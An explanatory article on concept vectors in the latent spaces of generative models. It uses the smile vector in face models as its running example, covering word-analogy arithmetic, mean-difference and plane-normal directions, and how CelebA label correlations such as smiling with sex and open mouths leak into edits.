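# Concept vectors in latent spaces: adding a smile to a face by vector arithmetic

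## What a latent space is and what it means to add a smile

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data, such as pictures, resembling its training data. Many generative models of faces represent each face as a list of, say, a few hundred numbers. One part of the model turns a picture into the list, and another part turns the list back into a picture. Between these two steps, a user can do arithmetic on the numbers. Researchers found in 2015 that adding the same list of numbers to the lists for many different faces often makes each face smile.

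The edit has three steps, none of which involves retouching the mouth or retraining the model. First, an encoder network converts a photograph into its latent code z, the list of numbers that represents it. The user then multiplies the smile vector s, a list of the same length, by a step size α and adds the result to z. Finally, the generator (called the decoder in some models) turns the sum z + αs into a picture. Suppose a code had only three numbers, z = (0.4, −1.1, 0.7), and the smile vector were s = (0.5, 0.2, 0). With α = 2, the new code would be (1.4, −0.7, 0.7). With α = 0, the model returns its own reconstruction of the original, and a negative α should make a smiling face serious.

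The latent space is the space of all such codes, and a vector like s is a direction in it. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet uses the term "concept vector" for a direction along which one recognisable property changes. The section *Generating images with variational autoencoders* gives the smile as an example. If z is the code of a face, z + s is the code of the same face smiling. Chollet takes the example from Tom White, of the Victoria University School of Design in New Zealand, and says such vectors exist for essentially any independent dimension of variation, such as whether a face has sunglasses.

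### Two kinds of model and one set of photographs

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that train together. The encoder compresses a picture into a short code, the decoder reconstructs the picture from that code, and training penalises the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Plain autoencoders tend to have badly organised latent spaces. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which two groups introduced independently around the end of 2013, adds randomness and a constraint. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the model samples the code as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The decoder has to restore the same picture from a slightly different code each time, so codes near μ come to decode to similar faces. The constraint is a second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's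 distribution of codes is from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a Gaussian centred on zero with the same width in every direction. This penalty gathers the codes of all the faces around the origin and leaves few gaps between them.

The two penalties ensure that a small step in the code makes a small change in the picture. But the prior is a Gaussian of equal width in every direction, which looks the same after any rotation, so nothing in it reserves a direction for smiling or separates smiling from age. The textbook's 2025 edition therefore seems to go too far when it concludes, in the chapter *Image generation*, that a continuous space of few dimensions forces every direction to carry a meaningful variation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has a clean smile direction.

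A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a random code z from the prior into a picture. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), where x is a real picture and G(z) a generated one, and adjusts the generator to lower it. In 2015, GANs produced sharper faces than VAEs. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, compared the two on small face pictures and found that the plain VAE drew the middle of the face well but blurred towards the edges. A GAN has no encoder, so editing a given photograph first requires a search for a code that reproduces it, which is called inversion. The StyleGAN family of GANs also has several latent spaces in which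 the vector can be added. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many steps, have since almost entirely replaced GANs, and Chollet's 2025 edition leaves GANs out.

To find s, most methods need examples of faces with and without a smile. Most early work took them from MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, which holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, including smiling, eyeglasses, bangs and pale skin, and is marked with the positions of five facial landmarks. That makes just over eight million labels, about twenty times as many as in the largest earlier public collection, according to *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced CelebA. The models can be trained without the labels. Larsen and colleagues trained on the photographs alone and used the labels only afterwards,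 to look for directions.

CelebA has two properties that affect any smile vector computed from it. Its smile label is yes-or-no, so it doesn't distinguish a faint smile from a broad laugh. Some of its labels also tend to occur together. Larsen and colleagues warned that heavy makeup and lipstick appear on the same faces so often that a simple method cannot separate them.

### Arithmetic on words

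The idea of adding a concept came from work on language. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the vectors a small language model used to represent words. The model was trained only to predict text, on 320 million words of broadcast news. The difference between its vectors for "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between "car" and "cars", and king − man + woman gave a point very near queen. They assumed that every pair of words in a given relation differs by the same vector, called the offset, and tested this on 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?". The best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, whereas guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time.

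In a two-dimensional example, man is at (2, 1), woman at (2, 4), king at (6, 2) and queen at (6.2, 4.8). The step from man to woman is (0, 3). Adding it to king gives (6, 5), and queen is the nearest word to that point. The four words form almost exactly a parallelogram. Cognitive scientists had already proposed this as a model of human analogy, which Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, trace to Rumelhart and Abrahamson in 1973.

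The famous example depends on a rule in the program, which discards the words of the question before searching for the nearest word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) mention this rule in a parenthesis in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper behind the widely used word2vec vectors. When Linzen (2016) lifted the rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word (king, in the example) in 93% of cases and the second word of the question (woman) in another 5%. Linzen also tried a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word. It solved 70% of the plurals, and going in the opposite direction from the offset still solved 45%. Much of the apparent success on plurals therefore came from "bananas" lying close to "banana".

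The size of the effect depends on the vectors. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated the test on word2vec vectors from Google News, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% once the program could return the input words. A typical answer was that man is to king as woman is to king. The paper is mainly about claims of prejudice in word vectors. If a program is not allowed to answer "doctor" to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it will always give some other word, so that word alone is poor evidence of bias.

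The starting word ends up nearest to the sum because the offsets point in different directions. Their length is not the problem, since Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found them about as long as they need to be. Suppose queen in the example stays three units from king but moves to (8.9, 2.8). The sum still lands on (6, 5), which is now 3 units from king and 3.6 from queen. When two offsets are equally long, the sum lands nearer to the target than to the start only if the angle between them is under 60 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.5. The average cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec vectors were all below 0.5, so one should expect king as the answer. They were 0.295 for inflections such as plurals, 0.198 for facts such as capital cities and 0.031 for relations such as synonyms.

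Fournier and colleagues tested whether the offsets of true pairs (France to Paris, China to Beijing) are more parallel than those of shuffled pairs (France to Beijing, China to Paris). Their score is the probability that two true offsets are more similar to each other than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance. Inflections scored 0.851, facts 0.559 and dictionary relations 0.539. True pairs therefore do share a direction, though the effect is strong only for grammar and barely above chance for meaning. The comparison with shuffled pairs matters because country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another, which makes all offsets from a country to a capital roughly parallel. An offset can lead reliably from countries to capitals without leading from France to Paris in particular.

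People's judgements of analogies also give the parallelogram some support. Liu and colleagues had people rate answers to word analogies, some written by humans and some by six language models. Raters tended to prefer the models' answers when these fitted the parallelogram better than the human ones, but showed no such preference when the models' answers were closer to the third word of the question. However, closeness to the third word was better overall at predicting which answers people and models produced. The parallelogram may therefore describe good analogies better than it describes how people or models arrive at them.

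*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why constant offsets appear. It treats each word as a string of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not) and supposes that each attribute influences the neighbouring words in a text independently of the others. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors built from those logarithms are also sums with one term per attribute, so switching one attribute from no to yes shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the other attributes are, and king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The theory also explains the odd earlier finding that an analogy persists after all the word pairs that exemplify it are deleted from the text.

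The proof is about words, but it shows that a constant offset depends on an independence condition, which faces may not meet. In CelebA, makeup and lipstick are not independent, and there is no reason to assume that smiling is independent of all other attributes.

Linzen's criticism does not apply to faces in its original form. A word program must go from the landing point to a word in its vocabulary, and the result depends on which words the rules allow. A generator decodes the landing point itself, so if z + s is almost the same as z, the picture visibly shows an unsmiling face. The problem of the shuffled pairs does apply to faces, because a vector may reliably lead from the region of unsmiling faces to the region of smiling ones but produce a different person's face.

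### Three separate claims

Anyone who calls s a smile vector is making three claims at once.

One claim is that the same vector s works for every face. For any code z, the face generated from z + αs smiles more than the face generated from z. Establishing this requires a test on a large number of faces that were not hand-picked. A row of well-chosen examples is not enough, because the claim covers all faces, including those in profile, those with beards and those already laughing.

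Another claim is that the effect grows steadily with α. If a separate classifier scores each picture for smiling, the score should rise as α rises, ideally by about the same amount for each equal step. This can hold only over a limited range, because a mouth can stretch only so far and a large α moves the code into a region where training placed few or no faces, so the generator may produce anything. A careful statement of the claim therefore gives that range.

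The remaining claim is that nothing else changes, so age, sex, hair, glasses, pose and background stay the same and the person remains recognisable. When other attributes change along with the smile, researchers call it entanglement. They usually use a face-recognition network to check whether identity is preserved. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a real smile also lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes count as part of the smile before they can measure unwanted ones.

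Each of these can fail while the other two hold. One vector might gradually widen the smile on every face but also make every face look ten years younger. Another might change only the smile, and do so gradually, on faces turned toward the camera, but do nothing to faces in profile. A third might change only the mouth on every face, but have no visible effect until α reaches some value at which the closed lips abruptly become a grin. If the test included few profiles, a classifier might detect a smile in about 95% of the edited pictures for all three vectors at one fixed α.

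## Smile vectors computed from averages of faces

The first smile vectors were computed from generated faces. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on about 350,000 faces from web photographs. They had no encoder to convert real photographs into codes, so they generated faces from random codes, picked examples of each kind they needed, and did arithmetic on their codes. Valenzuela, Segura and colleagues (2021), in *Expression Transfer Using Flow-based Generative Models*, summarized the best-known result as smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man = smiling man.

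Radford and colleagues also did the same sum on pixels instead of codes, and got a noisy overlap of faces that did not line up. To show that the result does not depend on one exact code, they added small random amounts to the code from the original sum and generated eight neighbouring faces.

The results were unstable when Radford and colleagues used one example of each kind, but became consistent when they averaged the codes of three examples of each before adding and subtracting. This is probably because a code contains much more than the intended concept. The code for the smiling woman also includes her hair colour, her pose and the background, all of which go into the sum.

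Suppose each code is the sum of a part common to all examples of the concept and a personal part that varies at random from face to face. Adding and subtracting three single codes leaves three personal parts in the result. Because these parts are independent, their variances add whether the codes are added or subtracted, so the combined personal part is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as that of one ordinary face. A random code of 100 standard Gaussian numbers has a length close to 10 and seldom falls outside the range from 8 to 12, so a combined personal part of length 17 is far from anything the generator received in training. (Radford and colleagues drew uniform numbers, for which the ratio is the same.) Averaging three codes for each term divides the variance of each personal part by three, which brings the total back to that of one ordinary face.

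The resulting smiling man is a plausible face, but he isn't any of the three neutral men whose faces were averaged, so this famous demonstration does not show that one can make a given person smile. Radford and colleagues came closer in another experiment in the same paper. They made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and adding it to random faces reliably turned them. If each average covered four faces, the difference between the averages still contains a random component about 0.7 times as long as a whole face code. Other features would probably shift along with the pose, but the paper reports no measurement of this.

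### Averages over labelled photographs

Larsen and colleagues removed both limitations a few weeks later. Their model combined a VAE with a GAN and therefore had an encoder, so they could compute the code of every photograph in CelebA. For each of the 40 labels they averaged the codes of all the photographs with the label, averaged the codes of all those without it, and subtracted:

s = (average code of smiling faces) − (average code of unsmiling faces)

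This is the mean-difference vector, and most later work starts from it. CelebA has roughly 97,000 smiling and 105,000 unsmiling faces. Averaging over that many faces reduces the random variation left in the vector to less than half a percent of the length of a typical latent code, so the particular individuals in the sample have almost no effect on it.

Larsen and colleagues judged the results by eye. When they added the vector for bangs, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the existing hair, which is good evidence that the decoder generates bangs to suit each face rather than pasting in an average set. The vector for "male" was less precise because it tended to add a mustache as well.

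Far fewer photographs are enough to get a usable vector. Hou, Sun and colleagues used 1,000 faces with each label and 1,000 without in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016), which leaves a random remainder of about 4.5%. They added the smile vector to an unsmiling man in ten equal steps, from α = 0 to α = 1, and the smile widened smoothly. Subtracting it from a smiling woman changed only the shape of her mouth, as far as they could see. Hou, Sun and colleagues used the same method with 2,000 faces in each group and a model that produces sharper images in *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019), and again reported that other attributes stayed as they were. Both papers base these findings on a few example faces, which give some support to the claim that the effect grows steadily with α, but little to the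 claims that the vector works on every face and changes nothing else.

Another weakness of a VAE is that even its reconstruction at α = 0 is a somewhat different face, because its encoder and decoder are only approximately inverse to each other. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) applied the same method to Glow, a flow model, which does not have this problem. A flow model is a long chain of steps that a computer can run exactly in either direction, so it can turn a picture into a code and then turn the code back into the identical picture. The code is not compressed, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel has a code of 196,608 numbers, whereas Hou and colleagues used 100.

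Kingma and Dhariwal trained Glow on 30,000 high-resolution CelebA faces without labels, then used the labels to subtract the average code of faces without an attribute from the average code of faces with it. OpenAI's announcement, *Glow* (2018), gives the method in a few lines of code, which multiply this difference by a number α between −1 and 1 and add it to a face's code. At α = 1, the code moves in the smiling direction by the full difference between the unsmiling and smiling averages. OpenAI cited Glow's exact encoder as an advantage over VAEs, whose encoder and decoder are guaranteed to match well only for images like those in their training data.

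However, the exact encoder guarantees a perfect picture only at α = 0. Valenzuela and colleagues tested larger values using OpenAI's trained Glow and 20 web photographs of each of five well-known people. They took the code of one photograph of person A with some expression, subtracted the average code of A's 20 photographs, and added α times the difference to the average code of person B. Judged by eye, values of α between 0.3 and 0.5 worked. Lower values left B's face almost unchanged, and higher ones gave poor pictures.

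They then scored the pictures with a face-recognition network. As α rose, the edited face moved steadily further from B's average face, and past about 0.6 it was typically closer to A than to B. A program that rates the movements of individual facial muscles gave a similar range, with A's expression usually reproduced best at an α between 0.3 and 0.5. Errors were considerably larger for people who were not white. Valenzuela and colleagues suspect this is because about 80% of the faces in CelebA are white, but five people are too few to settle that. The experiment does show that identity can drift well before α reaches 1, even in a model that reconstructs every photograph perfectly.

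### Why removing a smile made faces look male

Averaging over more faces removes random differences between the two groups. But if the groups also differ systematically in something other than the smile, the difference between their averages will include that too, however many photographs are used. Tom White, whose smile example Chollet used in his textbook, encountered this problem publicly.

In 2016 White set up a Twitter bot called Smilevector. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Turning that frown upside down with creative coding*, it looked for pictures of people, checked whether each person was smiling, and then added or removed a smile, showing the change as a short animation. Its subjects included a portrait of Benjamin Franklin. The bot worked by adding a mean-difference vector, as White (2016) explained in *Sampling Generative Networks*. Engadget guessed incorrectly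 in *Twitter-bot plasters creepy smiles on celebrities' faces* (June 2016) that it found a similar person's grin, resized it and morphed it onto the face.

White noticed that when the program removed a smile, the face also became more masculine. He traced this to CelebA, where women are more likely to be smiling than men. His paper gives the share of all the photographs that falls into each combination of smile and sex, and does the same for smile and open mouth:

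| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 25% |
| Women | 31% | 27% |
| Mouth open | 36% | 12% |
| Mouth closed | 12% | 40% |
| All photographs | 48% | 52% |

In White's table for CelebA, smiling men make up 17% of the photographs and unsmiling men 25%, so about 40% of the men smile (17/42). Smiling women make up 31% of the photographs and all women 58%, so about 53% of the women smile (31/58). In his text, White gives these rates as 42% and 58%, which are the shares of men and women in the collection, so he seems to have copied the wrong row. The collection is still biased towards smiling women, but the gap is 13 percentage points, not 16.

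A simple model shows how this gap gets into the smile vector. Suppose every code is a sum of a common starting point b, a vector s if the person smiles, a vector m if the person is male, and a personal remainder that averages out over many faces. Of the smiling faces, 17 in every 48 are male, so their average code is b + s + (17/48)m. Of the unsmiling faces, 25 in every 52 are male, so theirs is b + (25/52)m. Subtracting gives

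s + (17/48 − 25/52)m = s + (0.35 − 0.48)m ≈ s − 0.13m

In this model, the vector that White's program used was therefore a smile plus about an eighth of the change from male to female. Adding it makes a face smile and look slightly more feminine. Subtracting it gives −s + 0.13m, which removes the smile and adds maleness, as White saw. The unwanted part grows with the step size α. At α = 2, it is a quarter of the difference between the average man and the average woman with the same expression, including hair, jaw, makeup and anything else that goes with sex in photographs of celebrities.

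Open mouths have a much larger effect. Of the 48 smiling faces, 36 (75%) have an open mouth, compared with 12 of the 52 unsmiling ones (23%). If o is the vector for opening the mouth, the same subtraction gives s + (0.75 − 0.23)o, or about s + 0.52o. Most people open their mouths when they smile for a photograph, and White regarded this correlation as a fact about smiling, but he attributed the correlation with sex to the way the photographs were sampled. The arithmetic is the same for both correlations. Whether the added mouth opening is an error depends on what the user wants, since s + 0.52o cannot give somebody a closed-lip smile.

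The model also predicts that the vector for an open mouth, computed in the same way, is about o + 0.52s. Even if s and o are perpendicular and equally long, the computed vectors for smiling and an open mouth have a cosine of about 0.82, so they point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this pattern in two image classifiers, where the CelebA labels for smiling, an open mouth and high cheekbones gave very similar vectors. For smiling and male, the predicted cosine under the same assumptions is about −0.25. This fits less well with the results of Hou and colleagues, who compared the vectors for 13 labels, including male, and described smiling as uncorrelated with most of the others, naming only a weak negative correlation with pale skin. Perhaps the underlying directions for smiling and male are not quite perpendicular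 in their model, or perhaps faces do not add up as neatly as the calculation assumes. The sign and rough size of the predicted effect seem more reliable than its exact value.

### Balancing the groups

White corrected the imbalance by copying photographs from the smaller groups until the smiling and unsmiling sets had the same mix of faces, and then computing the averages as before. If he copies smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women until each group is as large as the group of smiling women, half the faces in each set are male. The averages are then b + s + 0.5m and b + 0.5m, and their difference is s. Balancing the four combinations of smile and open mouth likewise changes the difference from s + 0.52o to s.

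Removing both terms at once takes eight groups, one for each combination of smile, sex and mouth. If the smiling and unsmiling sets contain the same proportion p of men and the same proportion q of open mouths, the averages are b + s + pm + qo and b + pm + qo, and subtracting the second from the first again leaves only s. Neither proportion has to be one half.

Balancing works because it compares smiling and unsmiling faces of the same sex. The balanced vector is the average of two differences, one between smiling and unsmiling men and the other between smiling and unsmiling women. Radford and colleagues computed only the second difference, subtracting neutral women from smiling women, so sex cancelled out. Larsen and colleagues averaged over all of CelebA, which made their vector much more precise but no longer ensured that sex would cancel out.

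The photographs have to be balanced by sex within the smiling group and within the unsmiling group, not just overall. If someone picks 100 men and 100 women at random from CelebA, about 40 of the men and 53 of the women will be smiling. Men then make up 43% of the smiling faces and 56% of the unsmiling ones, so the coefficient of m is still −0.13. *CAT* (2022) reports a related problem in programs trained to recognise facial attributes. Balancing CelebA by sex alone did not make the programs fair, and the attributes still differed in frequency between the sexes.

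White showed with example faces that the balanced vector removed smiles without adding male features. He also made a grid in which a single face smiles more from left to right and opens its mouth more along the other axis. The grid includes combinations that are uncommon in CelebA, such as a broad smile with closed lips. He did not use a separate classifier to count how often apparent sex changed across a large set of faces edited with the original and balanced vectors, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

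### What balancing cannot repair

Balancing becomes harder with every property held fixed, because each yes-or-no label doubles the number of groups. Seventeen labels make 131,072 groups, with fewer than two CelebA photographs per group on average, and all 40 labels make about a trillion. Many groups would be empty with far fewer labels, and copying photographs can't fill an empty group. If a group has only a few people, copying their photographs many times also brings back the random differences that averaging was supposed to remove.

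Balancing removes the maleness from the smile vector, but it cannot make one vector right for everyone if men and women smile differently in the latent space. If the step from unsmiling to smiling is s₁ for men and s₂ for women, the balanced vector is (s₁ + s₂)/2, which may not suit either group.

The most serious limit is that balancing needs a label for each confounding property. White ran into this when he tried to sharpen his VAE's blurry pictures. CelebA labels blurry photographs, so he used those labels to compute a blur vector and subtracted it from every code before decoding. The faces became sharper but also brighter. White concluded that the labellers were more likely to call a dark photograph blurry. Photographs taken in poor light may also really be blurrier, which would produce the same vector. He could not easily balance for brightness because CelebA has no label for it. A program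 could have computed one from the pixels, but most properties of a face cannot be labelled that way.

He solved this by making the examples himself. He blurred a copy of each photograph in a large training set, encoded the originals and the copies, and subtracted the originals' average code from the copies' average. He called the result a synthetic attribute vector. Subtracting it from the codes of faces made them noticeably sharper, without the brightening.

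This method is stronger than balancing because both sets contain the same people, in the same light and with the same expressions. The coefficient of every other property is therefore exactly zero, including properties nobody has labelled or thought of. The method only works if the change can be produced artificially. A filter can blur a picture, but in 2016 no filter could add a smile to a face, which is what the smile vector was meant to do.

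Because people can smile on request, a smile vector can also be made from two photographs of the same person. In *Neural Puppet* (White, 2016), a demonstration at the machine-learning conference NIPS, visitors could have two photographs taken of themselves and use the difference between the two codes as a new vector, which the program then applied to other faces. Unlike the unstable single-example arithmetic of Radford and colleagues, this method subtracts codes for the same person, so most of what is specific to that person cancels out. The vector still includes anything else that changed between the pictures, such as a tilt of the head, and any peculiarity of the visitor's smile. Averaging the differences over many people would remove most of these effects, but it would require a collection of paired photographs, and CelebA is not such a collection.

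Later researchers have looked for ways to separate concepts without filling every group. Erogullari and colleagues start from vectors that amount to mean differences and adjust them together, penalizing any pair that is not perpendicular. In one of their examples, a vector for "necktie" may also add a mustache to the face in a diffusion model, while the adjusted vector adds only the necktie. The adjusted vectors distinguished photographs with a property from those without it almost as well as the original vectors did. Perpendicular vectors are not always the right goal, though, because some concepts are related. A real smile lifts the cheeks, so the true directions for smiling and high cheekbones may well lie close together, and forcing them apart would remove part of the smile. Erogullari and colleagues partly allow for this by letting users choose which pairs to push apart and how strongly.

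The other approach is to estimate the effects of all the labels at once. In the simple model above, one can fit b, s, m and o together to all the codes by least squares. The fit separates the effects even when some combinations are rare, provided that the effects add. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much joint estimation can matter, although it studies image classifiers and measures which concepts are present in their activations rather than editing pictures. The paper uses artificial images for which the right answer is known. It includes concepts that have no influence on the network and varies how strongly they are correlated with concepts that do. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the weight that a standard method gave the irrelevant concepts by examining one concept at a time grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With the paper's joint method, it grew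 by a factor of 1.2 at most.

Rane and colleagues also report how much of the variation in the activations the supplied concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share can mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the network represents the listed concepts in a way that no straight direction captures. It doesn't identify any missing concept. White had no such measure for his blur vector and discovered the brightness only by looking.

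### The smile vector as a detector

A program that adds smiles to some faces and removes them from others must first identify which faces are smiling. White found that the smile vector can also be used for this. The score for a face is the dot product of its code and the smile vector, found by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. The face is classified as smiling if its score is above some threshold. For the code z = (0.4, −1.1, 0.7) and the smile vector s = (0.5, 0.2, 0) from the earlier example, the score is 0.20 − 0.22 + 0 = −0.02. After the edit with α = 2, the code is (1.4, −0.7, 0.7) and the score is 0.56.

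White proposed this as a way to measure how well attribute vectors work, which until then people had mostly judged by eye. He computed a vector for each of the 40 labels in two models, a VAE and a GAN with an added encoder, and measured how accurately each vector classified photographs. For smiling, the accuracy was 87% with the VAE and 68% with the GAN. The best result he lists for a classifier trained on the labels is 92%. Labeling every photograph "not smiling" would be correct 52% of the time, so 87% is impressive for a vector computed by subtracting two averages in a model trained without labels.

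The detection score does not show that the vector represents only a smile. A detector that answered "smiling" whenever the mouth was open would be right on 76% of the photographs (the 36% with an open-mouthed smile and the 40% with neither a smile nor an open mouth), which is better than the GAN's smile vector. Maleness in the vector can also raise the score, because men in the test photographs smile less too. Balancing the groups may therefore make a vector better for editing and slightly worse as a detector.

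The GAN's result suggests that a vector can also produce smiles while detecting them poorly, because White's example of faces gradually gaining and losing a smile comes from a GAN of the same type. The GAN was also much weaker than the VAE on open mouths (67% against 78%) and high cheekbones (68% against 81%), but within a few points of it on most other labels. Its encoder may have failed to record expressions accurately even though its generator could draw them.

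The score also can't be used to check whether an edit worked. Adding αs to any code raises its dot product with s by α times the squared length of s (0.58 in the example), even if the decoder turns the new code into a smear. Checking the edit requires decoding the new code and running a separate classifier on the picture.

Averaged over all 40 labels, White's detectors look almost as accurate as the best trained classifier, with 86% for the VAE and 84% for the GAN against 87%. Much of this accuracy comes from rare labels. The most imbalanced label in CelebA has a ratio of 43 photographs to 1, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018), and *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) shows that this label is baldness. A program that answers "not bald" to every picture is right 43 times out of 44, or 98% of the time, the same score as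 both of White's detectors. The table below compares his results with those of a program that always answers "no".

| Label | Always "no" | White's VAE | White's GAN | Best trained classifier in White's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Pale skin | 96% | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Double chin | 95% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Blurry | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Eyeglasses | 93% | 95% | 94% | 99% |
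| Mouth open | 52% | 78% | 67% | 93% |
| Smiling | 52% | 87% | 68% | 92% |

These figures give no evidence that the vectors detect any of the first four labels. The vectors may detect these labels, but the figures wouldn't show it, because a threshold chosen to give the most right answers will be so high that almost every face gets a "no". On three of the four, always answering "no" beats the best trained classifier, so comparing averages over all 40 labels is close to meaningless. A fairer measure averages the accuracy on photographs with the label and the accuracy on photographs without it, so that a constant answer scores 50%. *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* uses this measure. PANDA, one of the trained classifiers on White's list, reaches 96% on baldness by ordinary accuracy but only 74% by the balanced measure.

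About half the faces in CelebA are smiling, so the 87% accuracy for smiling is one of the few figures in White's list not inflated much by an uneven split. A trained detector does about as well on similar codes. Hou and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, which uses the flat boundary that best separates smiling from unsmiling codes, to the codes of their two VAEs and reached 87% with one and 91% with the other.

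## The smile direction as the normal of a separating plane

A flat boundary between smiling and unsmiling codes, like the one Hou and colleagues fitted, can be used to add smiles as well as detect them. Its normal, the unit vector perpendicular to it, points from the unsmiling side to the smiling side, so a user can add it to a code in place of a mean-difference vector. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) based an editing method, InterFaceGAN, on this idea. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, then measured how much else changes in the edited faces.

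### From 500,000 generated faces to one direction

All the examples come from the generator, so the method needs a smile classifier but no encoder. Most of the early experiments used PGGAN, a GAN that predates StyleGAN and was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA.

Shen and colleagues drew 500,000 random codes of 512 numbers each and generated a face from every one. They needed that many partly because PGGAN seldom produces faces with glasses. A classifier they had trained on CelebA's labels then scored each face for smiling, age, gender and glasses. It also located the eyes, nose and mouth corners, which they used to compute which way the head was turned. For smiling, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left the other 96% out of the search for a direction because the classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous faces.

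They then fitted a linear support vector machine to 14,000 of the 20,000 codes. This classifier places a flat boundary between two groups to leave the widest possible gap on either side, with a penalty for points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. The boundary is the set of codes z for which n·z = 0, where n is its unit normal. To edit a face, the user replaces its code z with z + αn.

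Because n has length 1, the edit raises n·z by exactly α. The method assumes that the smile score is proportional to n·z, so equal steps should raise the score by equal amounts. The numbers in a PGGAN code are independent standard Gaussians, so n·z is a standard Gaussian too, and α is measured in its standard deviations. Adding 2n moves a face from the boundary to n·z = 2, a value that only about 2% of random faces exceed.

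To check that a flat boundary exists at all, Shen and colleagues tested each plane on the 6,000 extreme faces they had held back and on the 480,000 faces they had not selected:

| Property | Clear cases | All other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

Every plane agreed with the classifier on over 95% of the clear cases and over 75% of the rest. With 512 numbers per code, a plane can fit almost any labelling of 513 points, but not of 14,000. The test faces were also new, so the separation is real. It is much weaker for ordinary faces, where the smile plane disagrees with the classifier on more than one in five. Some of those disagreements must be classifier errors. The figure for glasses is the least impressive, since always answering "no glasses" would probably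 be right for more than 80% of faces from this generator.

People can also supply the labels. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a plane between good and bad pictures, and repaired some of the faults by moving latent codes along the plane's normal.

### The normal and the mean difference

Shen and colleagues fitted a plane to the same kind of examples that White and others averaged. Whether the plane's normal points in the same direction as the difference between the averages depends on the shape of the distribution of codes.

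Suppose the codes follow a Gaussian centred on zero with covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose also that a face smiles exactly when t = n·z is positive. The variance of t is then σ² = nᵀΣn, and the covariance of z with t is Σn. For Gaussian quantities, the average code among faces with a given t is

E[z | t] = (Σn/σ²) t

The average of t is σ√(2/π) among the smiling faces and −σ√(2/π) among the others. Putting these into the formula and subtracting gives

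mean difference = 2√(2/π) · Σn/σ

The mean difference therefore points along Σn, whereas the normal is n. As long as the label depends on the code only through t, keeping only the extreme faces or letting the classifier make random mistakes changes the length of the mean difference but not its direction.

If Σ is the identity matrix, as it is for PGGAN's codes, the mean difference is about 1.6n and the two methods give the same direction. Under these assumptions, Shen and colleagues could have obtained almost the same vector without training a support vector machine, by subtracting the average of their 10,000 least smiling codes from the average of their 10,000 most smiling ones.

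The normal and the mean difference point in different directions when the cloud is stretched. If each code consists of two independent numbers with variances 9 and 1, and n = (0.6, 0.8), then Σn = (5.4, 0.8). The normal makes an angle of 53 degrees with the first axis, while the mean difference makes an angle of 8 degrees, because smiling faces differ from unsmiling ones mostly in the number that varies most. *FastCAV* (2025) gives the reverse relation, in which Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. In this example, that would turn (5.4, 0.8) back into the direction of n. Neuroscientists use the same relation to interpret classifiers of brain scans, multiplying the classifier's weights by Σ to recover the pattern in the data, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional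 Connectivity* explains.

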